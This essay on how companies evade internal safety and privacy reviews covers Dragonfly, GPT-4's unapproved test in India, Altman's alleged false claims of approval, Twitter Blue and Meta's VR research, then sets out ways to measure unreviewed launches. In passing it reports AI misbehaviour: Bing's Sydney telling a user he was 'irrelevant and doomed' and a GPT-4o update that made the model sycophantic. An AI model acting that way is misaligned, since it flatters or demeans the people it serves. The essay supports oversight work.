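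In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models until its safety and security measures caught up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The public may therefore wait months for a model that Anthropic's researchers can use from the fifteenth day to build its successor.

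## When reviewers are not told: cases from Google, OpenAI, Twitter and Meta

Reviewers can't question work that nobody tells them about, whereas a renamed or split launch at least leaves a form or a log entry they can check. They may also know about the work but not about the meeting where executives discuss it, or be told that somebody has already approved it. Former staff and journalists say all of this happened at Google and OpenAI. In most of these cases, the people accused are executives or a business partner rather than a product team in a hurry. Much of the evidence comes from anonymous sources and people on one side of a dispute, so some of it is much weaker than the rest.

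### Google's Dragonfly

Dragonfly was a search engine that Google began planning for China in 2016. It would have blocked thousands of terms, such as "human rights" and "student protest", and linked people's searches to their phone numbers. Google requires legal, privacy and security reviews of every new product before launch, according to The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project*. The November 2018 article draws on interviews with four people who worked on Dragonfly. Three were anonymous, and the fourth was Yonatan Zunger, an engineer with 14 years at Google who took charge of the project's privacy review in January 2017.

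Zunger learned at an early meeting that the system would depend on a Chinese partner company with data centres in mainland China, where the government could easily access users' search records. He said he warned the executives that users might face interrogation or detention for their searches. By his account, Scott Beaumont, Google's head of operations in China, opposed the review from the start and wanted it to be a formality. The privacy and security staff planned to check, among other things, whether hackers could break into the system and whether users would control their own data. Beaumont allegedly replied, "I don't know if I want you asking those questions."

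The six to eight reviewers carried on anyway. In a report of more than a dozen pages, they concluded that the Chinese authorities would expect Google to function as part of their system of policing and surveillance. They also concluded that Google would find it difficult or impossible to fight government requests in court, or even to tell users about them.

Zunger planned to present these findings to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and other senior leaders, but the company kept postponing the meeting. It took place in late June 2017 without Zunger or the security team, because nobody had told them about it. He believed the omission was deliberate. An oversight could also explain it, but that seems less likely after the months of hostility he describes.

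There may be few written records that could settle the question. Two anonymous sources said that Google's leaders often discussed Dragonfly only in person and took no notes at high-level meetings, to reduce the paper trail. Zunger, who was already leaving for another job, doesn't know what happened to his report. Only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 employees knew about the project, and three sources said that managers threatened to fire team members who talked about it.

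Google declined to answer The Intercept's questions, and Beaumont didn't respond. Caesar Sengupta, a Google vice president, replied on Twitter that there had been "no sidelining of privacy and security" and praised Beaumont's integrity. In *Leadership of Google's Dragonfly Project*, Ryan Gallagher (2018), who was defending his own Dragonfly reporting for The Intercept, points out that Sengupta mentioned having worked on the project but not that he had helped to lead it. Sengupta's denial is evidence, but he had a stake in the answer. Zunger's account is stronger because he gave his name and described events he took part in, and the three anonymous sources backed up what he said about Beaumont. However, Zunger inferred the reason for the missed meeting.

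It is debatable whether this was a bypass. Google's rule required review before launch, Dragonfly never launched, and the reviewers did write their review. If Zunger is right, the executives let the review happen but kept the reviewers away from the people who would act on it, and the work continued. In October 2018 Pichai publicly called Dragonfly an "experiment", but managers had told the team to get it ready for launch between January and April 2019, or sooner. By then the engineers had spent more than a year building it, which would have made a late objection much harder to accept.

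### The search data from 265.com

A second episode in the Dragonfly project was a much clearer bypass of review. Google's privacy staff are supposed to review any analysis of people's search queries. Dragonfly's engineers used queries from 265.com, a Chinese web directory that Google had bought in 2008. When visitors searched there, the site sent them to Baidu, Google's main competitor in China, but Google apparently stored the query first.

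According to The Intercept's *Google’s Secret China Project “Effectively Ended” After Internal Confrontation*, the engineers took sample queries from this data and looked at which websites Google would have shown in response. They then used a tool they called BeaconTower to check whether China's internet censorship system blocked each site. They built the resulting list of thousands of banned websites, including Wikipedia and the BBC, into the prototype so that it would leave those sites out of its results.

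Nobody told the privacy team, which found out from The Intercept's reporting in August 2018. Its members confronted the executives in charge of Dragonfly, and after a series of discussions Google told the engineers to stop using the data. The engineers switched to Chinese-language queries from people in countries such as the United States and Malaysia. Those people search for different things than mainland users do, so the engineers could no longer make the results accurate for the mainland. Google moved several groups of engineers to projects for other countries. Two sources said the dispute had effectively ended work on the search engine.

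All of this rests on anonymous sources, and Google didn't respond to a request for comment. The two sources may also give the privacy team too much credit, because executives had plenty of other reasons to drop Dragonfly. By then human rights groups, US senators, the vice president and many of Google's own employees had attacked it. But the order to stop using the 265.com data was a direct response to a specific complaint. The privacy team evidently had enough authority to stop the practice, but couldn't use it until it learned what was happening.

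In early 2019 Google said that nobody was working on Dragonfly any more, but the secrecy continued. Google normally evaluates employees through fairly open peer reviews, but The Intercept reported that year that senior managers had set up closed committees to assess the people who had worked on Dragonfly. Two sources thought the managers feared that an open process would let the rest of the company read the documents.

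### GPT-4 in India

OpenAI and Microsoft ran a joint deployment safety board whose job was to review new models for major risks before public release. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI and was building its models into Microsoft products, including the Bing search engine.

On November 23, 2022, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot named Sydney had said "you are irrelevant and doomed", according to Fortune (2023), which couldn't confirm that the exchange was authentic. Microsoft later acknowledged that Sydney was a precursor to the new Bing, which it released in February 2023. But the complaint doesn't show which model the chatbot used. Microsoft told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature based on "earlier models" in India since late 2020. A Microsoft manager had said that Sydney had run in several markets for a year without negative feedback of this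 kind, and then admitted that his team had missed some cases.

The allegation about the safety board became public in June 2024, in a New York Times article that the NZ Herald also published. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, said some employees believed that the Indian version of Bing contained GPT-4, which OpenAI hadn't yet released. He had heard that Microsoft ran the test without the safety board's approval. He said that after the board received reports of Bing's strange behaviour, it did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the product more widely.

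Microsoft denied it. A spokesman, Frank Shaw, said the Indian tests had used no OpenAI models, and that a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved Microsoft's first GPT-4 product in early 2023. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that this was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article. The complaint was second-hand and Microsoft had flatly contradicted it, so a reader in 2024 had good reason to doubt it.

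Kokotajlo was apparently right. In April 2026 The New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* reports their finding that OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead without clearance. After the investigation appeared, Microsoft confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, almost two years after denying it.

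The sources are less clear about what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, knew. Tasha McCauley, a member of the board of directors, heard about the test informally after a board meeting. Windows Central, summarising earlier reporting by The Wall Street Journal, adds that an employee told her, and that Altman had attended the meeting but hadn't mentioned the test. Zvi Mowshowitz goes further in *OpenAI #12*, a commentary on the Journal's reporting, and writes that Altman "allowed" Microsoft to launch it. That is hard to reconcile with Madhyamam's account, in which OpenAI advised against the test and its leadership didn't learn of it at the time. Either Altman knew by the time of the meeting and kept a breach of the safety process from the directors, or Microsoft and some of OpenAI's own staff hadn't told him either.

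Either way, Microsoft started it, and a partner is difficult to control because it doesn't answer to the developer's managers. OpenAI also had strong reason to avoid falling out with its main investor. Its most effective control would have been to withhold the model until the safety board approved its use. Once Microsoft could run GPT-4 for real customers, the approval requirement worked only if Microsoft chose to follow it.

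The breach seems to have had few consequences. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New Yorker that it was "kind of completely ignored". This is consistent with Microsoft's statement that the later release was approved, since a panel can properly approve a product in February without asking why customers were already using it in November.

### Approvals that had not been given

The other two allegations about the safety board concern what Altman told his colleagues. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal, he told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022 that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the documents and found that it had approved only one.

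This is a different problem from an unreviewed launch, because the directors were overseeing the safety process, not carrying it out. If they thought specialists had already assessed the risks of two features, they had no reason to ask about them. A false report of approval therefore keeps the people who check the reviewers from doing so. The report could have been a mistake, since a chief executive who has heard that the enhancements are "going through review" might remember this as approval. But an honest mistake would have had the same effect on the directors, and Toner could have discovered it in the same way.

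Hagey reported that in 2023 Altman told Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, that the legal department had decided GPT-4 Turbo didn't have to go through the safety board. The company's top lawyer said he had not told Altman that.

Murati later repeated the accusation under oath, in a video deposition that lawyers showed in court in May 2026. She testified that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth. She had checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel. *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (Shopifreaks, 2026) quotes her as saying that what Kwon said and what Altman said "were not the same thing".

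An exemption for GPT-4 Turbo might have been reasonable. It was a faster and cheaper successor to a model that the safety board already knew, and even Mowshowitz, who thinks OpenAI's directors were right to fire Altman, considers the decision to skip the review "not crazy". If Altman had told the safety board in writing that he was exempting the model and why, its members could have objected. According to Murati, he instead attributed the decision to lawyers, though none had given that opinion. This made an objection less likely, because most people won't argue with a legal opinion. The testimony concerns what Altman said about the exemption, and doesn't by itself establish that OpenAI released the model without any review.

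The accounts of this conversation mostly lead back to Murati, who now runs a competing AI company. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, collected dozens of examples of Altman's alleged dishonesty for the directors, but most of the support came from Murati's screenshots. Hagey's article appears to rely heavily on the same material. However, Murati testified under penalty of perjury and named someone who could contradict her. Kwon's recollection is the most valuable check, since his advice was in question.

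Altman testified, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). This general defense doesn't answer the specific claim about Kwon. OpenAI's reply to Kokotajlo and the other critics in 2024 was similarly broad. A spokesperson said the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems", and that employees could raise concerns through channels such as an anonymous hotline.

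The trial didn't settle whether Altman told the truth about the safety board. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now owns a competitor, had sued the company, Altman and Microsoft for allegedly betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. The safety board came up only as evidence about Altman's character. On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury took two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. It didn't rule on the merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The jury's role was advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict the same day (OPB, 2026, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

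### Twitter Blue

At Twitter, the reviewers knew about the launch, but the company allegedly gave them too little time to review it. In May 2022 Twitter paid a $150 million penalty for targeting advertising with phone numbers and email addresses that people had provided for security. It also accepted a Federal Trade Commission order requiring it to review the privacy and security risks of new products before launching them.

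Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and dismissed about half of its staff within days. On November 9, less than two weeks after the purchase, Twitter launched a new version of its Blue subscription, which gave a verification check mark to anyone who paid $8 a month. The heads of privacy, information security and compliance resigned the next day. In a September 2023 court filing, the US Justice Department cited former employees' testimony that the company had moved too fast to follow its own security and privacy review process.

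Pranksters bought check marks and impersonated companies, including the drug maker Eli Lilly, and Twitter suspended sign-ups within days. Impersonation is not mainly a privacy risk, so it would be wrong to blame the rushed privacy review. Even a full privacy review might have approved the product.

The company, by then renamed X, argued that the commission's investigation was biased and out of control. It asked the court to end or change the order and to excuse Musk from testifying. The judge refused in November 2023 but didn't decide whether the launch had broken the order. The filing is one party's argument in that dispute, though the former employees testified under oath.

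Musk had no power to waive this review, because a federal order required it. The launch otherwise resembles an open override, since he made no secret of it. Any AI developer is in a similar position if the law requires its internal reviews, for instance under California's SB 53. Its chief executive may be able to overrule the reviewers, but can't excuse the company from holding the review.

### Meta's research on children in virtual reality

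The allegations against Meta concern the information that reviewers need rather than a particular launch. In September 2025, current and former employees gave Congress documents that they said showed the company had suppressed research on child safety in its virtual reality products. The Washington Post reported on the documents, and two former researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a Senate subcommittee.

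They traced the problem to late 2021, soon after another former employee, Frances Haugen, leaked internal studies of the harm Meta's products did. Meta then tightened its rules for research on sensitive subjects, including children. Staff said company lawyers screened and sometimes blocked such research. Lawyers also advised researchers to involve them in the work, so that attorney-client privilege might keep it confidential, and to describe their findings more vaguely. Sattizahn said his manager ordered the deletion of a recording in which a German teenager reported that adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother, who was under 10, in virtual reality.

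Meta replied that the critics had combined a few examples to support a false story. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies in its virtual reality division on social issues, including young people's safety, since the start of 2022. It also said privacy law requires companies to delete data about children under 13 if they collected it without a parent's verified consent.

The reply about deletion is plausible for the recording, but it doesn't explain the advice about vague language. The 180 studies are relevant, since a company that wanted to know nothing wouldn't have approved them, but they don't show what the lawyers removed or how many projects researchers gave up on before asking for approval. To judge the allegation, somebody would have to compare the researchers' original proposals and drafts with the versions the lawyers approved.

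Meta's case differs from the others, in which people allegedly withheld information from reviewers. At Meta, lawyers allegedly used a required review of research to keep information from everyone else. The lawyers were outside the research team, and the researchers seem to have gone through the review. But if the lawyers did what the staff describe, the product team could have given a safety reviewer an honest submission that didn't mention strangers approaching children, because nobody had been allowed to find out about it.

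### Whether strict review caused the evasion

The table sets out what people allegedly withheld in each case and how it became known.

| Case | Who allegedly withheld it | What they withheld | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dragonfly, leadership meeting | Google executives | Notice of the meeting | Zunger told The Intercept 17 months later |
| Dragonfly, 265.com data | People working on the project | The use of search queries | The Intercept reported it |
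| GPT-4 in India | Microsoft | The test | Users complained and an employee told a director |
| GPT-4 enhancements | Altman | The lack of approval for two of the three | Toner asked for the documents |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Altman | The lack of a legal exemption | Murati asked Kwon |
| Twitter Blue | Musk and his managers | Enough time for review | Former employees testified |
| Virtual reality research | Meta's lawyers | Findings about children | Staff gave documents to Congress |

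These cases give only limited support to the idea that making review quicker and lighter will fix evasion. A company will try that remedy if it believes that gatekeeping provokes evasion, as Sloss's description of developers who turn launches into "flag flips" suggests.

Slow review does not explain Dragonfly well. None of The Intercept's sources said the privacy review took too long. They said that the executives feared leaks and internal opposition, and that the reviewers had already found the project would make Google part of a surveillance system. Even if the review had taken one day, the executives would have had the same reason to keep its results from being discussed, and perhaps a stronger one, because the bad news would have arrived sooner.

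The OpenAI cases fit that explanation even less well, if Kokotajlo is right that the company's safety measures "rarely seemed to slow anything down". By his account, Microsoft bypassed a review that was already lenient, though it may have expected a refusal in this case because OpenAI had advised against the test. We don't know why Altman would have wanted GPT-4 Turbo to skip the safety board, but saving time is an obvious possibility. Time was certainly the problem at Twitter, but that was because the new owner had set a deadline, not because the reviewers had become more demanding.

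The cost model can still account for most of this, since for Dragonfly the risk that reviewers would block the project probably mattered far more than the delay. It also explains why powerful people might be the most tempted. Executives can lower the chance of detection by limiting who knows about the work, and they can reduce the penalty because they have authority over the people who would impose it. When OpenAI's directors fired Altman in November 2023, partly because they distrusted what he told them, nearly all the employees threatened to quit and he was back within days. Microsoft kept its partnership. A team lead who had logged a launch as a settings change could not have counted on that kind of support.

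"Gatekeeping provokes evasion" combines two claims. One is that slow and burdensome review drives people away, and the interviews with employees who worked around security rules support this well. The other is that any review with the power to stop a project gives the project's supporters a reason to avoid it. Dragonfly and the Indian test are better evidence for the second claim. Lighter paperwork does not reduce that motive, which will exist to some degree as long as reviewers can reject projects.

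These seven episodes don't show how common each kind of bypass is, because journalists and lawyers are more likely to investigate a chief executive than an engineer who picked "update" from a menu. Ordinary product teams may well account for most bypasses at most companies, and the evidence about delay and annoyance is still more relevant to them. But an AI developer's most dangerous models are also its most valuable, so its executives and partners will take a close interest in when they launch. For those models, the people with the strongest motive to avoid review may be the ones the reviewers report to.

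Zunger needed a way to get his report to Google's directors without going through the executives responsible for Dragonfly, and a rule that leaders couldn't discuss the project's risks without a reviewer present. Reminders and training for product teams would not have helped him. Gallagher couldn't establish how much the directors other than Pichai knew. Sergey Brin, a co-founder and board member, told employees that he hadn't heard of Dragonfly until the press exposed it.

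False claims of approval are easier to catch. Toner only had to ask for the documents, and Murati only had to ask the lawyer. A company could make such checks routine by refusing to act on any approval or exemption, even one relayed by the chief executive, until the person who supposedly gave it confirms it in writing. This would delay an executive who has simply misremembered by only a few minutes.

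This check depends on someone knowing about the launch. McCauley found out about the Indian test because an employee mentioned it to her. The employee had to be willing to go over Altman's head, and happened to have access to a director. Most employees never meet a director, which is one reason to have formal reporting channels and outside evaluators with their own access.

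## Measuring how much work goes unreviewed

The coverage rate is the number of launches a safety team reviewed divided by the number it should have reviewed. The team's own files show only the first number, so the team has to find the second somewhere else. Asking product teams to list their launches won't work, because a team that logged a launch as a settings change would probably leave it off the list.

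The Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor's *Information Technology Change Management Controls* (2018) covers changes to government computer systems in the first half of 2017. Every change the auditors tested had followed the state IT agency's standards. But most of the agency's systems had no way to detect changes that staff made outside the process, so the tests provide little information about changes that nobody submitted. In August 2015, an unauthorised change by a service provider had taken down the state's email for 23 hours.

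### Listing what shipped

The safety team should start with records that people keep for other reasons. Engineers keep a deployment log of software they put into service because they need it when something breaks. Flag settings show which features are on and for how many users. A model registry lists the versions of each model the company has trained, and compute allocations show what each team is running on the company's chips. These records can reveal a model that half the staff use although nobody ever launched it. Public release notes also help, because a team that wants customers to notice a feature has no reason to call it minor there.

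A company can automate part of this. The Minnesota auditors recommended software that regularly scans systems and compares them with a known baseline, so that any unexplained difference stands out. The agency replied that it had asked the legislature for the money in 2016 and 2017 and still couldn't buy the tools.

All of these records have gaps. A developer's deployment log may not include a model that a partner runs, as Microsoft ran GPT-4 in India. Release notes omit updates that the company considers too small to announce, as OpenAI considered the GPT-4o update that made the model sycophantic. Newly acquired companies may keep their own systems. In June 2015 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked Facebook how far an assessment of its privacy programme covered the companies it had bought in the previous two years, according to a letter published by the privacy group EPIC (2018).

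Old and obscure systems are another gap. The FTC's *Preliminary Finding of Facts in Support of the Order to Show Cause* quotes testimony that it was hard to be sure Facebook had never used certain data in a certain feature, because somebody would have to work through "the long tail of things", including systems that few people use.

The team then looks for a review of each item on the list. The review should cover the version that shipped and predate the release. Some items will fail to match only because the records are poor. The State Department OIG's *Audit of the Department of State's Information Technology Configuration Control Board* (2017) examined 13 old change requests that the department's review database still showed as open. None was still open; staff had withdrawn some and abandoned others, and nobody had updated the database. A person should therefore check each unmatched release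 before anyone accuses its team of avoiding review.

Suppose a company's records show 1,600 releases in a year. The safety team finds a matching review for 300 and a recorded exemption for 1,200. The other 100 have neither, so the reviewers read them all and decide that the scope rule covers 40. Assuming all 1,200 exemptions were correct, the coverage rate is 300 out of 340, or 88 percent.

### Sampling the exemptions

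Reading 1,200 exemptions closely would take too long, so the reviewers pick 60 at random. For each one, they look at both what the team wrote on the form and what it shipped. No reviewer judges an exemption they granted themselves. They find three releases that should have gone through review.

Three wrong exemptions in a sample of 60 is 5 percent, which suggests about 60 among the 1,200. The exact 95 percent interval runs from about 1 to 14 percent, or roughly 12 to 167 releases. A sample of 60 would contain three or more wrong exemptions less than one time in 40 if the true rate were below 1 percent, and three or fewer less than one time in 40 if it were above 14 percent. The interval is called exact because it uses these probabilities directly instead of the usual bell-curve approximation, which is unreliable when the sample contains only three cases.

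With 60 wrong exemptions, the coverage rate falls from 88 percent to 75 percent (300 of 400). Across the interval, the rate ranges from 59 to 85 percent.

Even if the reviewers had found no wrong exemptions, the true rate could still be almost 5 percent, or nearly 60 wrong exemptions in total. At that rate, a sample this size would contain no wrong ones about one time in 20 (0.95^60 ≈ 0.05). A larger sample narrows the interval, but slowly. If the reviewers read 300 exemptions and found 15 wrong ones, the interval would still run from about 3 to 8 percent.

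Random sampling is also a poor way to find a rare dangerous release. If one of the 1,200 releases is seriously dangerous, a sample of 60 has a 5 percent chance of including it. The reviewers should read every exemption that gives a model new tools or permissions, and sample the rest. They could also have a language model read all 1,200 and flag the doubtful ones, but they would still need a random sample to learn what it had missed.

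The US Postal Service's inspector general did a similar audit, reported in *Software Change Management for Engineering Systems* (2016). Auditors randomly sampled 190 of the 1,328 software change requests in a tracking system in 2015. Seven of them (3.7 percent) had bypassed the required approval, which suggests that between 20 and 100 of all 1,328 requests did. Some of the seven bypasses may have been excusable, because the service had no guidance on when managers could skip approval.

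The auditors also found that none of the 190 requests had a risk assessment, because managers had prioritized other work, such as installing mail-processing equipment. Coverage was therefore 96 percent if a review means an approval, and zero if it means a risk assessment. A safety team should decide which document counts as a review before it calculates coverage. The sample came from the tracking system, so it excluded changes that nobody had entered there.

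### Estimating the bypasses that nobody has found

A safety team with two separate ways to find bypasses can estimate how many there are in total using capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake. The ecologists catch some fish, mark them, release them and fish again. If 40 percent of the second catch have marks, the first catch probably took about 40 percent of all the fish.

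In the example, the company searched its logs and found 40 in-scope releases with neither a review nor an exemption. Suppose that interviewers who haven't seen this list talk to staff and hear about 30 such releases, 12 of which are also among the 40. The log search therefore found 12 of the 30, or 40 percent. If it also found 40 percent of all such releases, the total is 100 (40 × 30 / 12). The company knows about 58 of them (40 + 30 − 12) and has yet to find the other 42. A standard approximation of the uncertainty from chance alone gives a range of about 65 to 130 for the total.

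| What the safety team counts | Unreviewed in-scope releases | Coverage rate |
|---|---|---|
| Releases found in the logs | 40 | 300 / 340 = 88% |
| Also the estimated wrong exemptions | 100 | 300 / 400 = 75% |
| Also the estimated releases missing from the logs | 160 | 300 / 460 = 65% |

The last figure could plausibly be between 50 and 80 percent, because both estimates are uncertain. It is still more useful than 88 percent, which looks precise only because it leaves out most of the unreviewed work.

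The bigger problem is that the method assumes the two searches are independent. Suppose executives kept another 100 bypasses off the usual systems and mentioned them to almost nobody, so neither the logs nor the interviews reveal them. The safety team still has 40, 30 and 12, so it still estimates 100, but the true number is 200. Less extreme cases cause the same error. A big launch with a sloppy cover story is easy to find in the logs, and people also talk about it, so it tends to turn up in both searches. That increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

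Errors in the other direction are easier to prevent. If interviewers don't record releases that the company already knows about, or nobody realises that two names refer to one launch, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high. Missing three of the 12 matches would raise the estimate from 100 to 133.

Economists have used the method on companies that secretly fix prices. Ormosi (2014), in *A Tip of the Iceberg*, estimated that the authorities discover less than a fifth of the firms in cartels. The data cover 588 firms that the European Commission caught between 1985 and 2009, and Ormosi treated each year's investigations as a separate catch. But all the data come from one authority, so if the Commission never looks for some kind of cartel, that kind will be missing from every year and the true discovery rate will be lower than the estimate. In a related paper on the harm cartels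 do, Davies and Ormosi cautiously estimated that undetected harm is at least twice as large as detected harm.

A safety team should probably treat its own estimate as a minimum too. The secret work it misses may also be the most dangerous, as the executives' secrecy about Dragonfly suggests.

### Asking staff and tracing incidents

Staff know about bypasses that left no record, but they may not want to admit to them. Kirlappos and colleagues describe how this was handled when researchers interviewed 118 employees about shadow security. The company's head of information security promised that nobody would identify participants or follow up on what they said, and the company saw only aggregated results. A safety team could use an outside interviewer in the same way. For capture-recapture, the interviewer needs each launch's name to match it with the logs, but could keep the names confidential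 and report only the totals. The promise should state what the interviewer will do if somebody describes an ongoing danger.

An anonymous survey reaches more people. But in a team of six, nobody may believe it's anonymous, especially if the form asks for a job title. Two survey designs protect people even if somebody sees their answers.

In a list experiment, the company randomly splits its staff into two groups. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "I worked on a launch that slipped by a month", and each person reports only how many are true. The other group sees the same four and a fifth: "I worked on a release that should have had a safety review and didn't." If the first group averages 1.9 and the second 2.1, the difference suggests that 20 percent of staff have worked on such a release. Nobody can tell who they are unless someone in the second group answers "five", so the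 company should choose harmless statements that are rarely all true of the same person.

In the other design, each person flips a coin in private. People who get heads answer "yes" whatever the truth is, and people who get tails answer honestly. If 60 percent of the answers are "yes", about 50 points come from people who got heads. The other 10 points come from the half who answered honestly, so about 20 percent of staff have worked on an unreviewed release.

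This protection makes the results less precise. If 20 percent of 400 respondents said yes to a direct question, the margin of error would be about 4 points. With the coin method, it would be about 10 points. With the list experiment, it could easily be 20, which would make the result almost useless. A company with a few hundred product staff should probably use the coin method, or ask directly and accept that some people will lie.

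All these surveys count people rather than launches, so one unreviewed launch by a team of 30 could produce 30 admissions. They also miss anyone who didn't know the rule applied. A survey's sponsor may also have an interest in the result. For example, Dark Reading's *New Survey* reports that half of IT professionals make undocumented changes to their systems, but the article promotes software for detecting such changes.

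The safety team can also look for unreviewed work by tracing each incident to the change that caused it and checking whether anyone had reviewed that change. This requires a record of every change, including unapproved ones. The Minnesota auditors noted that when a system fails, technology leaders ask what changed and consult a record of approved changes. An unauthorised change, like the one that took down the state's email, would not be in that record.

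The share of incidents that come from unreviewed work can differ from the share of work that goes unreviewed. Suppose a third of in-scope releases skip review but cause half of the incidents. They then cause twice as many incidents per release as the reviewed ones. Review may be preventing incidents, or teams may be skipping it for their riskiest releases, and these figures alone aren't enough to tell which. Equal rates would be a reason to check what the review is achieving.

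The safety team should also trace faults that staff notice before anyone complains. In April 2018 Facebook introduced a limit that was meant to stop outside apps from receiving new private data about people who hadn't used them for 90 days. In June 2020 a Facebook engineer noticed a coding oversight that let some apps keep receiving that data, according to the FTC's preliminary findings. Tracing such a fault could show whether anyone reviewed the code and, if so, why the review missed the problem. But many harms from an AI model will never produce an incident report, so this method will find only some of the bypasses that matter.

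### Warning signs

A full count might take place once a year. In between, the safety team can watch for signs that teams are skipping review, such as a fall in submissions after the company tightens a rule. If teams submitted 30 launches a month before the change and 20 afterwards, ten launches a month may be skipping review. But teams may also have rushed launches through under the old rule, or dropped risky features rather than wait for the new review. If the deployment log shows that teams are still releasing as much as before, and the same kinds of features, the reviewers should look for the missing submissions.

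Late submissions are another sign of avoidance. A team that submits a launch for review the evening before the announcement may be trying to make a refusal too embarrassing for the company. Or it may have learned only that afternoon that the rule applied, or changed the design late.

Reviewers are often to blame for late approvals. The State Department OIG examined 54 technical reviews and found that 24 missed their deadline, which was 14 days for a routine request. One was 896 days late. If a release has a submission but no decision, the team may have waited for months before releasing without one. That is still a bypass, but telling the team about the rule won't prevent another one.

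The share of exempt work may also rise. In the example, 75 percent of releases were exempt (1,200 out of 1,600). If that rose to 85 percent the next year, teams might be relabelling their launches, the company might have published clearer guidance, or engineers might have spent the year on maintenance. A new random sample of exempt releases would help show whether teams are relabelling, if it is big enough. Finding six wrong exemptions in 60, after finding three the year before, could easily be chance.

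If there are enough cases to test for it, bunching just below a review threshold is another sign that teams are avoiding review. Recording how the company learned of each bypass is also useful. If the company mostly learns of bypasses from journalists, as it did for Dragonfly's use of search data from 265.com, its own checks aren't working.

### Outside audits of Facebook's privacy reviews

Outside assessors have examined Facebook's privacy programme since 2013, under two orders from the FTC. The early assessments were weak. Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*, found that the assessors of Google and Facebook relied on statements by the companies' own managers. Such an assessment can be circular, because managers assert that the programme is reasonable and the assessor certifies it on that basis. Managers also can't report problems they have overlooked,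 and most of the FTC's privacy cases involve problems that a company overlooked or failed to disclose properly.

Gray cites a security expert's example of how an assessment differs from an audit. An assessor checks that the company has a policy requiring strong passwords, while an auditor tries to set up an account with a weak one. An AI company could audit its review gate the same way, by asking an engineer to try to ship a harmless dummy feature without approval and recording what, if anything, stops it.

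The Star's *PwC had cleared Facebook's privacy practices in leak period* (2018) reports that the auditing firm PwC found Facebook's privacy controls were working well enough during a period when the consultancy Cambridge Analytica gained access to millions of users' data. The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy* reports that PwC's next assessment, which ran to February 2019, found that Facebook had not effectively implemented its safeguards. Facebook's privacy programme may have become worse between the two assessments. But the scandal had broken by the second one, so PwC may have looked harder.

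The order the FTC (2019) then negotiated is much stricter. Facebook must review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before introducing it, and each quarter it must give the assessor a list of all its privacy decisions. The assessor must identify the evidence behind each finding, including any sampling and testing, and may not rely primarily on managers' assertions. These requirements also cover WhatsApp by name, which closes one possible gap in the inventory.

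The quarterly list would miss any product that never went through review, because there would be no decision to list. To find such a product, the assessor would have to compare the list with independent records of what Facebook shipped. The public can't easily tell how far this happened. In a letter about the first assessment under the new order, Facebook (2021) acknowledged that the assessor had found gaps and weaknesses. The details and many of the numbers are redacted in the published letter, which contains no coverage rate. The assessor wrote that "substantial additional work is required", according to MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*. A company spokesman told MLex that the FTC had decided what to redact, with input from the company and the assessor.

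The dispute continued in 2023, when the FTC said that the breadth and significance of the gaps posed substantial risks to the public. Facebook's parent company, Meta (2024), replied that it had addressed all of the assessor's 2021 findings. An outsider can't settle this without the missing details. Meta might have good commercial reasons to hide how its systems work, but publishing one percentage and how it was calculated would reveal very little. AI developers could publish the same about their safety reviews.

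Such audits can also take a lot of staff time. Meta said in *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy* (2023) that people had already spent more than 200,000 hours on the two-year assessment then under way, roughly the work of 50 people full time for two years. That assessment covered a whole privacy programme at a very large company. One reviewer could check a sample of 60 exemptions in perhaps two weeks, if each takes about an hour.

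### What monitoring does to trust

A company could find more bypasses by reading its employees' messages, but this would probably leave it with fewer written records and make staff less willing to speak to interviewers. People who expect somebody to read their messages can talk in person instead, as Google's leaders reportedly did about Dragonfly. Kirlappos and colleagues also warn that monitoring for breaches is expensive and that heavy-handed enforcement increases tension between security staff and everyone else.

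Deployment logs and flag settings are less intrusive because they record what happened to the product, and engineers already expect colleagues to look at them. To limit intrusion further, the safety team could tell staff which records it uses, publish coverage rates for whole divisions rather than named engineers, and read private messages only when investigating a specific, serious allegation. These limits will let some bypasses go undetected. A company training very dangerous models might reasonably accept more surveillance around those models than around a change to its shopping assistant.

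Staff also notice whether honest answers change anything. In the shadow security interviews, some employees had been willing to report problems with the security rules, but the company appeared to ignore them. If several teams tell an interviewer they skipped review because the queue was five weeks long, and it is just as long a year later, the next interviewer will probably hear about fewer bypasses. The safety team could then mistake the drop in reports for better coverage.

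## Writing a scope rule that labels cannot defeat

Teams can avoid review by renaming, splitting or reclassifying their work because most scope rules depend on a description that the team writes. A stronger rule depends on facts that the team can't change without changing the work. No wording achieves this completely, and each improvement takes time, so a company has to decide which loopholes are worth closing.

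### Triggers based on effect

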